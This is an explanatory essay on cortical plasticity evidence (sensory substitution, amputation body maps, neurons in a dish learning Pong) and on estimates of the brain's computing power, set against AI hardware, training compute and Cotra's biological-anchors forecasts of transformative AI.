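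A brain scan can show that an area is active, but not that the person needs it. To test whether blind people need the visual cortex, researchers have disrupted it with magnetic pulses applied through the skull. In one experiment, the pulses doubled the number of mistakes blind people made in reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer find it suspicious that pulses there did more harm than pulses over the area that receives touch from the reading hand, which should matter more if the task was to feel the dots. In a later experiment, pulses over the visual cortex interfered with processing the meaning of words. That could explain the Braille errors, but it would mean the visual cortex plays a part in language, which is a bolder claim than that it plays a part in touch. Makin and Krakauer also warn that the effects of repeated pulses spread to other areas, which is a problem for both experiments.

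### The case against reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer set three conditions for saying that an area has truly reorganised. It must receive a new input, it must perform a computation that it doesn't perform in an ordinary brain, and the change must affect behaviour. They think no known case meets all three. In their view, the brain strengthens existing connections, within a plan that the genes laid down.

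Their best evidence from blindness is that sighted people show weak versions of the same effects. After sighted volunteers learned to read Braille by touch, reading it activated an area associated with written words, as it does in blind readers. Researchers have also used activity in sighted people's visual areas to work out what category of object a sound came from. If the signals were already reaching these areas, blindness may only have strengthened them.

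Surgeons have also removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who had been blind from birth. The children could see something immediately, and were even fooled by some visual illusions. If hearing and touch had taken over the visual cortex, it should have been of little use for sight. But some light may have passed through the cataracts and kept the visual circuits in use.

Researchers can test what a brain area does in deaf cats by cooling it, which temporarily switches it off. Cats born deaf are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision. They lost this advantage when researchers cooled an area that hearing cats use to locate sounds. Cooling the primary auditory cortex made no difference to their vision, and cooling a visual area left another group of deafened cats unable to locate lights. So an area that specialises in location had come to help with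 vision, but the primary auditory cortex had not taken on a visual role.

This looks like the opposite of the ferret result, probably because nobody had rerouted fibres from the cats' eyes to their auditory relay. Lack of sound is evidently not enough to turn primary auditory cortex into visual cortex. The cats are the better guide to how a brain adapts to deafness. The ferrets are the closer comparison for AI because they show what the tissue can do with a strong new input, and a developer reusing a network can connect it to whatever data they like.

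Strokes around the time of birth are further evidence against the strongest version of the universal learning hypothesis, that any patch of young cortex could do any job. If it were true, babies should recover well, but most have lifelong disabilities. Some children do develop normal language after a stroke on the left side, where most people mainly process it. They use the matching areas on the right, but those areas already take part in language in healthy people. However, a stroke can destroy long-distance wiring as well as cortex, so some babies may recover poorly because their healthy tissue doesn't receive the signals it needs to learn.

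Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's three conditions as reasonable for reorganisation in the strict sense, but they doubt that the strengthening of existing signals can explain why the visual cortex of blind people responds selectively to particular tasks and to their difficulty. A faint signal from a language area might make the visual cortex more active whenever someone speaks, but it would not obviously make activity rise with the complexity of the grammar, unless the signal itself rises with complexity, which is possible. People born blind also show stronger responses to language and mathematics than people who lost their sight as adults, as one would expect if young cortex is more flexible, though the effect of age varies with the task.

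### Body maps before and after amputation

A similar dispute concerns touch. The cortex contains a map of the body in which the hand lies next to the face. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* describes a study by Pons and colleagues of monkeys that had lost all sensation from an arm. The arm's part of the map now responded to touches on the face, across 10 to 14 millimetres of cortex. This became a famous case of one part of the cortex taking over another. *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* adds that the response was much weaker than in the face's own territory, and that connections already present may have caused much of the shift.

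Earlier studies had compared amputees with other people, so they could not show what had changed in any one brain. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three adults before surgeons removed an arm and for up to five years afterwards. All three still felt the missing hand and could try to move its fingers. The researchers used the scans from before the operation to train a program to recognise which finger a person was moving, then tested it on attempts to move the missing fingers. It was right about 90% of the time for one participant after a year and a half, and 67% for another after five years, both well above chance. The area that responded to the lips had not spread into the hand's area.

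Older methods could easily have missed this. An experimenter who can't stimulate the missing hand will test the face, the feet and other remaining parts, and label each spot on the map with whichever part produces the largest response. No spot can be labeled as the hand, so even a faint response to the lips can make them seem to have taken over the hand's area. Monkeys also can't report that they still feel a hand.

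The study had only three participants, but comparing each brain with its own past is a great improvement. The result counts against the idea that an adult's cortex is quickly reassigned when its input stops. It is weaker evidence on whether cortex can learn something new, because the participants kept trying to move their missing fingers, so the hand area kept its old function, and nobody gave it a new task.

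The consistent placing of brain areas can also be read in two ways. Supporters of universal learning can explain most of it by the inherited routes along which signals arrive. But some of the layout doesn't depend on sight. Xiao and colleagues describe evidence that even in people born without eyes, coordinated activity among the early visual areas follows the usual map of the visual field. This rules out a cortex with no inherited plan, though few supporters of universal learning believe in one anyway. The remaining dispute is about how much the plan contains, that is, how strong the cortex's priors are.

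### Neurons in a dish play Pong

Some researchers have removed the cortex's inherited plan almost entirely by growing neurons on a chip. In 2022 Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of the Australian company Cortical Labs, and colleagues published *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. They grew roughly 800,000 human or mouse cortical cells on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong, with one paddle and one ball.

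The culture received electrical pulses whose location on the chip signalled the ball's position and whose rate signalled its distance from the paddle. Activity in other regions of the chip moved the paddle up or down. The culture received a short, regular burst of pulses when the paddle hit the ball, and several seconds of irregular pulses when it missed. The team based this feedback on the free energy principle, a theory developed by their co-author Karl Friston. It holds that neurons tend to change in ways that make their input more predictable, so irregular pulses should act as a kind of penalty.

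Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the team compared the first five minutes with the rest. Cultures that got feedback returned the ball more often after the first five minutes, while those without feedback did not improve in the same way. The cultures played very poorly at first, and their rallies remained short. Even so, neurons with no body, eyes or natural layout changed their activity in a useful direction.

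In 2023, a large group of neuroscientists objected in the same journal to the words "sentience" and "intelligence". Their objection to these words doesn't affect the measured rally lengths. Kagan's group answered that by sentience they meant only that the cultures responded to sensory signals through adaptive internal processes. This is much weaker than the everyday meaning, which includes feeling, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the cultures felt anything.

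Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and colleagues then compared the cultures with three common deep reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency in a Simulated Gameworld* (2024). Deep reinforcement learning trains an artificial neural network by trial and error, using a numerical reward. The team limited the algorithms to about as much play as a culture gets in one session, and the cultures improved more on several measures of play. The pictures might have put the algorithms at a disadvantage, so the team also tried giving them simple coordinates instead, but the cultures still learned faster. The team reported the comparison again in a 2025 journal paper, along with an analysis of how connections in the cultures changed during play.

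Matching the amount of play was right, and trying simpler inputs made the comparison fairer. But the cultures and the algorithms received different feedback and had different starting points. Developers usually set up these three algorithms for training runs of hundreds of thousands or millions of steps, and some of them collect a large batch of experience before changing anything, so 20 minutes of play is a poor test of what they can learn. With enough training, such algorithms play Pong extremely well, which nobody has shown a culture can do. Algorithms designed to learn from little data would have been a harder test for the cultures.

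Cortical Labs also has a commercial interest in the result, because in 2025 it launched a computer that contains living neurons. That makes an independent replication more valuable. For now the evidence supports only the claim that the cultures learned faster at first than three particular algorithms at one simple game. Even if that holds up, it doesn't show that an ordinary cortex learns many things efficiently, since each culture learned only one task.

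### Reusing one transformer design

The ferret experiments suggest that one patch of cortex can learn to handle more than one kind of signal. Transformers can do this too. Their inventors designed them to translate text, but engineers have since used nearly the same architecture for very different data. They cut the data into pieces, turn each piece into a list of numbers, and train the network on the sequence, much as they would with words.

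In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut pictures into small squares and gave them to a transformer as if they were the words of a sentence. Alexander Rives and colleagues trained a transformer to fill in hidden amino acids in 250 million protein sequences. It also picked up information about the proteins' shapes, which it had not been given. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used a single set of parameters for 604 tasks, including captioning pictures, playing video games and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them.

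The picture experiment also shows how much data this generality can require. Dosovitskiy's transformer had few of a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about nearby pixels. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million pictures, but as well or better when trained on 300 million.

The ferrets' auditory cortex already had an inherited structure, so a pretrained transformer is a closer parallel than one retrained from the beginning. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Kevin Lu and colleagues took a language model trained on text and retrained only about 0.1% of its parameters, mostly where data enters and leaves the network, on tasks such as recognising pictures and classifying proteins. They froze the rest. The frozen model did about as well as a transformer trained entirely on the new task. Danielle Rothermel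 and colleagues later found that this result depended on the training settings, and that with better settings, models did better when all their parameters could change. So the circuits learned from text were of some use for pictures, but they were not a finished general-purpose processor.

Being reusable is therefore not special to the cortex. Engineers have to decide how to divide up the data for a transformer, but evolution has done similar work for the brain by providing eyes, ears and a thalamus that deliver signals in a usable order. In the ferrets, surgeons did some of it as well. Engineers can also reset a transformer and train it on something else at any time, whereas Sur's team had to operate on ferrets that were one day old. Sur still told Reuters, as quoted in Bioprocess Online (2000), that other areas of cortex could take over from a damaged visual cortex "in principle, but not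 in practice".

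## Estimating the brain's computing power in operations per second

The brain's computing power, like its adaptable tissue, could give it an advantage over AI, because a brain may do far more calculation each second than current computers do. Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on two numbers that a machine performs per second. Adding 1.5 to 3.2 is one FLOP. Brains have no such operations to count, so Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do everything a brain can do.

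Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to use in its forecasts of general AI. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a million billion operations a second, is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required, a million times as much, at under 10%. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

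### Why "enough" is different from "equivalent"

Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge anyone has seen is made of steel. An engineer can study the steel bridge and work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the same job, though a cleverer design might need far fewer. It is much less clear what it would mean for the steel bridge to be equivalent to some number of bricks.

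So he doesn't claim that the brain "runs at" 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The brain's equivalent could mean the least computing power that could do its tasks by any method, the amount needed to do them the way a brain does, or the amount needed by a system that engineers could actually find through training. These amounts could be very different.

The condition about software is just as important. Supercomputers first passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, and none of them could hold a conversation. Software here includes whatever a trained model has learned, and learning takes far more computation than using the result, so a computer fast enough to run a system with human abilities could be far too slow to train one. For example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much.

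Lack of knowledge can also be a bigger obstacle than lack of computing power. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, although computing power didn't seem to be the main difficulty.

### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith relies most on his "mechanistic method", which adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts. The estimate depends mainly on how much detail the imitation includes. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that imitating the brain would take anywhere from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a coarse model of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for one that includes the random behaviour of single molecules.

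Carlsmith limits the detail a brain model needs by focusing on signals between cells. What happens inside a neuron matters to the brain's tasks only if it affects the signals the neuron sends, so a model that reproduces those signals accurately can leave out much of the neuron's internal activity.

He begins with spikes arriving at synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he assumes that each receives between one spike every ten seconds and one spike a second. The brain could hardly supply the energy for the hundred spikes a second that some earlier estimates assumed. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

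A computer can imitate an arriving spike by adding the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP to cover complications, such as the way the effect of a spike builds up and fades over some 20 milliseconds. This gives

$$\underbrace{10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}}_{\text{synapses}} \times \underbrace{0.1\text{ to }1}_{\text{spikes per second}} \times \underbrace{1\text{ to }100}_{\text{FLOP per spike}} = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

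The receiving neuron then either fires or stays silent. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this step might seem cheap. But a simulation usually updates each neuron many times a second, even when no spikes arrive. The cost therefore depends on the choice of model:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
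| Simple unit of an artificial neural network | 1 | 100 | about 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 | 1,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for ions crossing the cell's membrane | 120 | 10,000 | about 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith's best guess is that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations already include more detail than the brain's tasks require.

The computing power needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain learns. Some of the changes are slow, so they probably take little computing power to imitate. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of the small spines where many synapses sit disappear and form over two weeks. Gradient descent, the method that trains most artificial networks, takes about twice as much computing power as running the network without learning. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which again gives at most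 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue, because most of them are slower or less precise than spikes. The three parts add up to about 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which he rounds to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ because the inputs are so rough.

This range could be too low because it includes operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

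The estimate could also be far too high, and Carlsmith finds the arguments for this more persuasive. He applies a similar calculation to Nvidia's V100, an AI chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less, because each useful operation takes many transistors. Neurons may also do their useful work in groups. The activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can often be summarised by about ten variables, so modelling those variables might be enough.

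### What one neuron is worth

The weakest step in the calculation is the estimate for a single neuron. At the top of Carlsmith's range, each neuron accounts for about a million FLOP/s. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found signs that the figure should be much higher in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They gave random inputs to a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, then trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and the millisecond at which it would fire. They needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate it well.

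Carlsmith worked from an earlier version of the study, in which the network had seven layers. For each millisecond of the neuron's activity, the network performed about 10 million multiplications and as many additions, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons required this much computation, the total would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than the level he thinks is very probably sufficient.

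Much of the complexity comes from the neuron's dendrites, the branches on which it receives most of its signals. Signals that arrive close together on one branch can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Beniaguev's team traced this complexity to the NMDA receptor, found at synapses. When they removed it from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough to reproduce the model's behavior.

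Even so, branches need not add much computation. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, advised Open Philanthropy on the project and suggested a simple way to see this. Suppose a neuron without branches adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a rule that takes 10 FLOP, or 1,010 FLOP in total. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies the rule, and the cell body then adds up the ten results and applies the rule once more. The total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer model of this kind to predict the firing rate of a detailed simulated neuron, and it accounted for 94% of the variation. But Beniaguev's team set out to predict individual spikes, which is harder than predicting an average firing rate.

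Much of the detail that Beniaguev and colleagues trained their network to reproduce may do no useful computing. Carlsmith points out that a system can be hard to predict without being able to do what its predictor does. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but the hurricane can't do the supercomputer's calculations. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, because a smaller one might work equally well.

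They proposed the reverse experiment but did not run it. Researchers would teach a living neuron a task that such a network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons are powerful computers. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised on the report, was very sceptical that one neuron could do it.

Brains and chips work so differently that each takes a lot of computation to imitate on the other. A person who multiplies two eight-digit numbers in their head uses a great many neurons for minutes and often gets the answer wrong, while a small circuit does it correctly in a few billionths of a second. If the computation needed to imitate something measured its computing power, that circuit would be as powerful as a large part of a brain. Beniaguev's result is good evidence that a cortical neuron is more complicated than a unit in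 an artificial network, but weak evidence that matching a brain's abilities would take 10²¹ FLOP/s.

### Scaling up from the eye

Carlsmith's functional method takes the computing power a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, and scales it up to the size of the whole brain. This avoids having to decide how much of the brain's biological detail to model.

The roboticist Hans Moravec applied this to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion, which took about 100 calculations at each point in his experience with robot vision. With a million fibres in the optic nerve and ten images a second, he got

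$$10^{6} \times 100 \times 10 = 10^{9}\ \text{calculations per second.}$$

The brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, weight, volume or energy use. That gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain.

But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. It adapts to changes in light, anticipates the path of moving objects, and responds when an expected flash fails to appear. Estimates based on newer artificial networks that predict the spikes of individual retinal cells are 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith gives these higher figures little weight, partly because researchers haven't shown that the networks need to be so large.

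He also tries the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. It uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. Two more numbers are needed, and he calls his values for both "very made-up". One is the share of the brain that does this kind of work, which in his middle case is 0.01% to 0.1%. The other is how much more computing the network would need to match people fully, since people recognise far more categories and cope better with unusual pictures. His middle value is 100 times. The result is

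$$\frac{10^{10} \times 100}{0.001} = 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{10^{10} \times 100}{0.0001} = 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP/s.}$$

This estimate falls within the range from counting synapses, but it depends on two invented numbers, and different choices for them could have given almost any result. Carlsmith takes it only as weak evidence that the range isn't much too low.

### Energy and bandwidth

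Physics offers another approach, which Carlsmith calls the limit method. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat. The minimum is the temperature T, multiplied by Boltzmann's constant k and the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, about 310 degrees above absolute zero, it is

$$kT\ln 2 = 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3.0 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules.}$$

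A brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would pay for erasing

$$\frac{20}{3.0 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}\ \text{bits per second.}$$

An ideal computer that erased one bit per FLOP could therefore perform at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s using the brain's energy. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith's own summary, lowers this limit to about 10²¹ for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ if the computer's multiplication circuits resemble today's.

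This limits what an ordinary computer could do with 20 watts, but matching a brain could in principle require more, because the brain may not do anything like a FLOP. For instance, two electric currents that flow into one wire add up without a separate step, but a digital computer that imitates the wire has to do the addition. In theory, a machine can also carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits. Carlsmith still thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, partly because several experts were confident that the brain is far less efficient than physics allows.

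His fourth method estimates computation from communication. Processors sit idle if data reaches them too slowly, so the amount of data a system moves is a clue to how much it computes. Christiano roughly estimated the brain's bandwidth and found it no higher than a V100's, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step along a connection, which gave 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps per second. The supercomputers it examined had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each such step per second, which implies 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain.

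The two answers differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith had not checked either. Bandwidth can't set a firm limit on computation anyway, because a small amount of data can require an enormous amount of work. For example, finding the prime factors of a single number about 800 bits long took about 900 years of processor time, spread over many processors.

### The brain and a current AI chip

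Carlsmith's example of an AI chip in 2020, the V100, performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. By Nvidia's specifications, its 2025 Blackwell Ultra chip performs about 50 times as many operations per second when it uses less precise, 8-bit numbers. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be precise enough to imitate synapses.

| | Human brain | Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s probably enough to match it | about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
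| Speed of one part | at most a few hundred spikes a second | about 2 billion clock ticks a second |
| Memory | about 60 to 600 terabytes | 0.288 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | about 6 to 600 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Power | about 20 watts | up to 1,400 watts |

The figures for the brain's memory are rough. They assume 4.7 bits per synapse, based on a 2015 study of synapse sizes by Thomas Bartol and colleagues, and count each arriving spike as one reading of a synapse.

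One chip now has five times the arithmetic speed that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain, and 20 chips would reach the top of his range. The chip's parts also work millions of times faster than neurons, so it can do far more steps in sequence in a given time.

The brain has a clear advantage in memory. Storing its synapse strengths would take about 200 to 2,000 of these chips. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of a human brain, he had no room for 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths, so his program had to regenerate the network's connections at every step.

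The brain's memory bandwidth is somewhere between equal to the chip's and nearly 100 times higher. The brain stores and uses information in the same place, whereas the chip has to move parameters from its memory to its processors. If a model stores each parameter in one byte and answers a single user, the chip reads up to 8 trillion parameters a second and uses each for one multiplication and one addition. It therefore does up to 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 0.3% of its capacity. AI companies avoid most of this waste by answering many users at once with the same parameters.

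Sharing parameters among users limits continual learning, because the parameters must stay the same for all of them. If each copy of a model changed all its parameters as it learned, as a brain changes its synapses, each copy would need its own memory and its own stream of data. Developers can instead give each copy a small set of parameters that changes while the rest stay fixed, but this is a narrower kind of learning.

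The brain is probably more energy-efficient than the chip too, but this depends on the estimate of its computing power. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain would do about 14 times as much computation per joule as the chip. At 10¹³, the chip would be about seven times as efficient. A machine that also matched the brain's memory would need 200 chips and use 280 kilowatts, 14,000 times as much power as one brain. It could serve many users at once, however, so it would use less power per user.

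None of these figures measures generality. A chip has the same speed and memory whether it runs a language model or a program that only plays chess. Counting brain parts doesn't measure it either. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, so if every neuron required the same computing power, its brain would need three times as much. Most of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The cerebellum also holds about 80% of a person's neurons, yet some of the very few people born without one reportedly have only mild intellectual impairments.

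## Forecasting general AI from the brain's computing power

Hans Moravec used his calculation from the retina to predict when AI would match people. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive with them. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written largely as imagined conversations, recounts both forecasts.

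The hardware Moravec predicted came early, since supercomputers had passed 10¹⁵ operations per second by 2008, but human-level AI did not come with it. Kurzweil's hardware prediction has not yet come true. A Blackwell Ultra chip has about a quarter of the speed he expected $1,000 to buy by now, and it costs far more.

Both forecasts also leave out training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system.

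### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to fill this gap in a long draft report in 2020. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) pointed out that Open Philanthropy's forecasts mattered a great deal to the field because it had about $20 billion behind it. Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computation to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A transformative model isn't quite the same as general AI, but general AI would probably qualify.

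Nobody knows how much computation such a model needs. Cotra reasoned that general intelligence had already been produced once, so the computation that went into the human brain might be a guide. She called each of several ways to count that computation an anchor. The table gives her anchors as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises them, with the FLOP needed to train the model using 2020 methods.

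| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's FLOP/s, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
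| Genome | The brain's FLOP/s and the size of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The evolution anchor treats natural selection as one search that found the human brain. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our possible ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. If neurons have existed for about 600 million years (2 × 10¹⁶ seconds), her total of 10⁴¹ FLOP works out to about 5,000 FLOP/s per animal, which is reasonable for a worm with about 300 neurons.

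The neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. They don't correspond to any process in nature. Cotra assumed that the finished model would do about as much computation as a brain while handling the same amount of information, and then estimated what it would cost to train a network of that size:

$$\text{training FLOP} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{subjective second}} \times \frac{\text{subjective seconds}}{\text{data point}} \times \text{data points}$$

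A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. The number of data points needed increases with the size of the network and comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size and its training data.

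The middle term is the horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, the result is known almost at once. If a model is learning to run a company, a year might pass before it is clear whether a decision was good, and that year would count as a single data point. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty, and her values for it range from one second to a billion seconds.

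The genome anchor also starts from the brain's FLOP/s, but gives the model only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. The idea is that engineers would search for compact instructions for building a learner, as evolution did, but with a faster method. The model is small, but training it still takes a great deal of computation because judging one set of instructions takes years of subjective experience.

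### Turning a FLOP requirement into a date

Cotra then estimated how soon developers would be able to afford the computation they needed. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for the same result every two to three years. After rising rapidly until 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

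With 2.5 years for the algorithms, these rates combine to

$$2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2} \approx 2.5\ \text{times per year.}$$

As an invented example, suppose the largest affordable training run in 2025 falls short of the requirement by a factor of 100 million. If the affordable amount of computation grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will meet the requirement in about 20 years, around 2045. Cotra's limits on prices and spending would push that date later.

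She repeated this for each anchor and combined the results according to their weights. The probability of an affordable transformative model was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved her median to about 2040. She had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, had come to think that short-horizon training might be enough, and had seen AI improve faster than she expected.

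### One lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check against real training runs. Thirty-two years is almost exactly 10⁹ seconds. With 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the level that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain's abilities, a lifetime of learning comes to

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP.}$$

The bottom of his main range, 10¹³ FLOP/s, gives 10²² FLOP, and the top, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, gives 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's figure in the first table is much higher because she assumed human designs would be less efficient than the brain and multiplied the central result by about 1,000. She then ruled out amounts so small that developers would already have succeeded with them.

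Published estimates of training computation, all of them approximate, now run past the whole range:

| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Lifetime at 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² |
| AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II (2019) | 10²³ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| **Lifetime at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s** | **10²⁴** |
| PaLM, a Google language model (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| **Lifetime at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s** | **10²⁶** |
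| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, after her adjustments | 10²⁸ |

Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as the central figure, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. If the largest training runs have kept growing about fourfold a year, the largest in 2026 use around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is still less than Cotra's adjusted anchor.

Some philosophers and scientists think general AI has already arrived, but there is no agreement that any of these models can do nearly all the mental work people do. So a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough by itself. This contradicts the simplest version of the lifetime anchor, according to which any sensible method would work once that much computation was available. It doesn't contradict Carlsmith's estimate, which assumed the right software.

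The brain may get more out of each operation because it has a better learning procedure, because evolution gave it a useful start, or because a child's experience is more instructive than internet text. Carlsmith's range may also be too low, although the brain's lifetime total would exceed Grok 4's only if the brain needed more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The table is not evidence that general AI is far off or that computation doesn't matter. Language models improved enormously as their training grew from 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The table also doesn't show that the brain uses computation better for every purpose, since Grok 4 learned from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

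The brain also seems to use far less computation per synapse than GPT-3's training used per parameter. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and its training used nearly 2 trillion FLOP for each. A brain that uses 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime and has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses uses only 1 to 10 billion FLOP for each. One reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* suggested that evolution may have built a larger brain than it would have if data were easier to get, because an animal can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, and both are very hard. An AI company can collect more data, and might reach the same performance with a much smaller network. Another reader replied that a larger network learns more from each new example, and that general AI needs this kind of learning. If both are right, the brain's sample efficiency comes partly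 from its size, and a developer could also get it by building a larger network.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that no calculation based on the brain's computing power can predict when general AI will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power tempts us only because we know less about how either turns computation into intelligence than about how they use energy.

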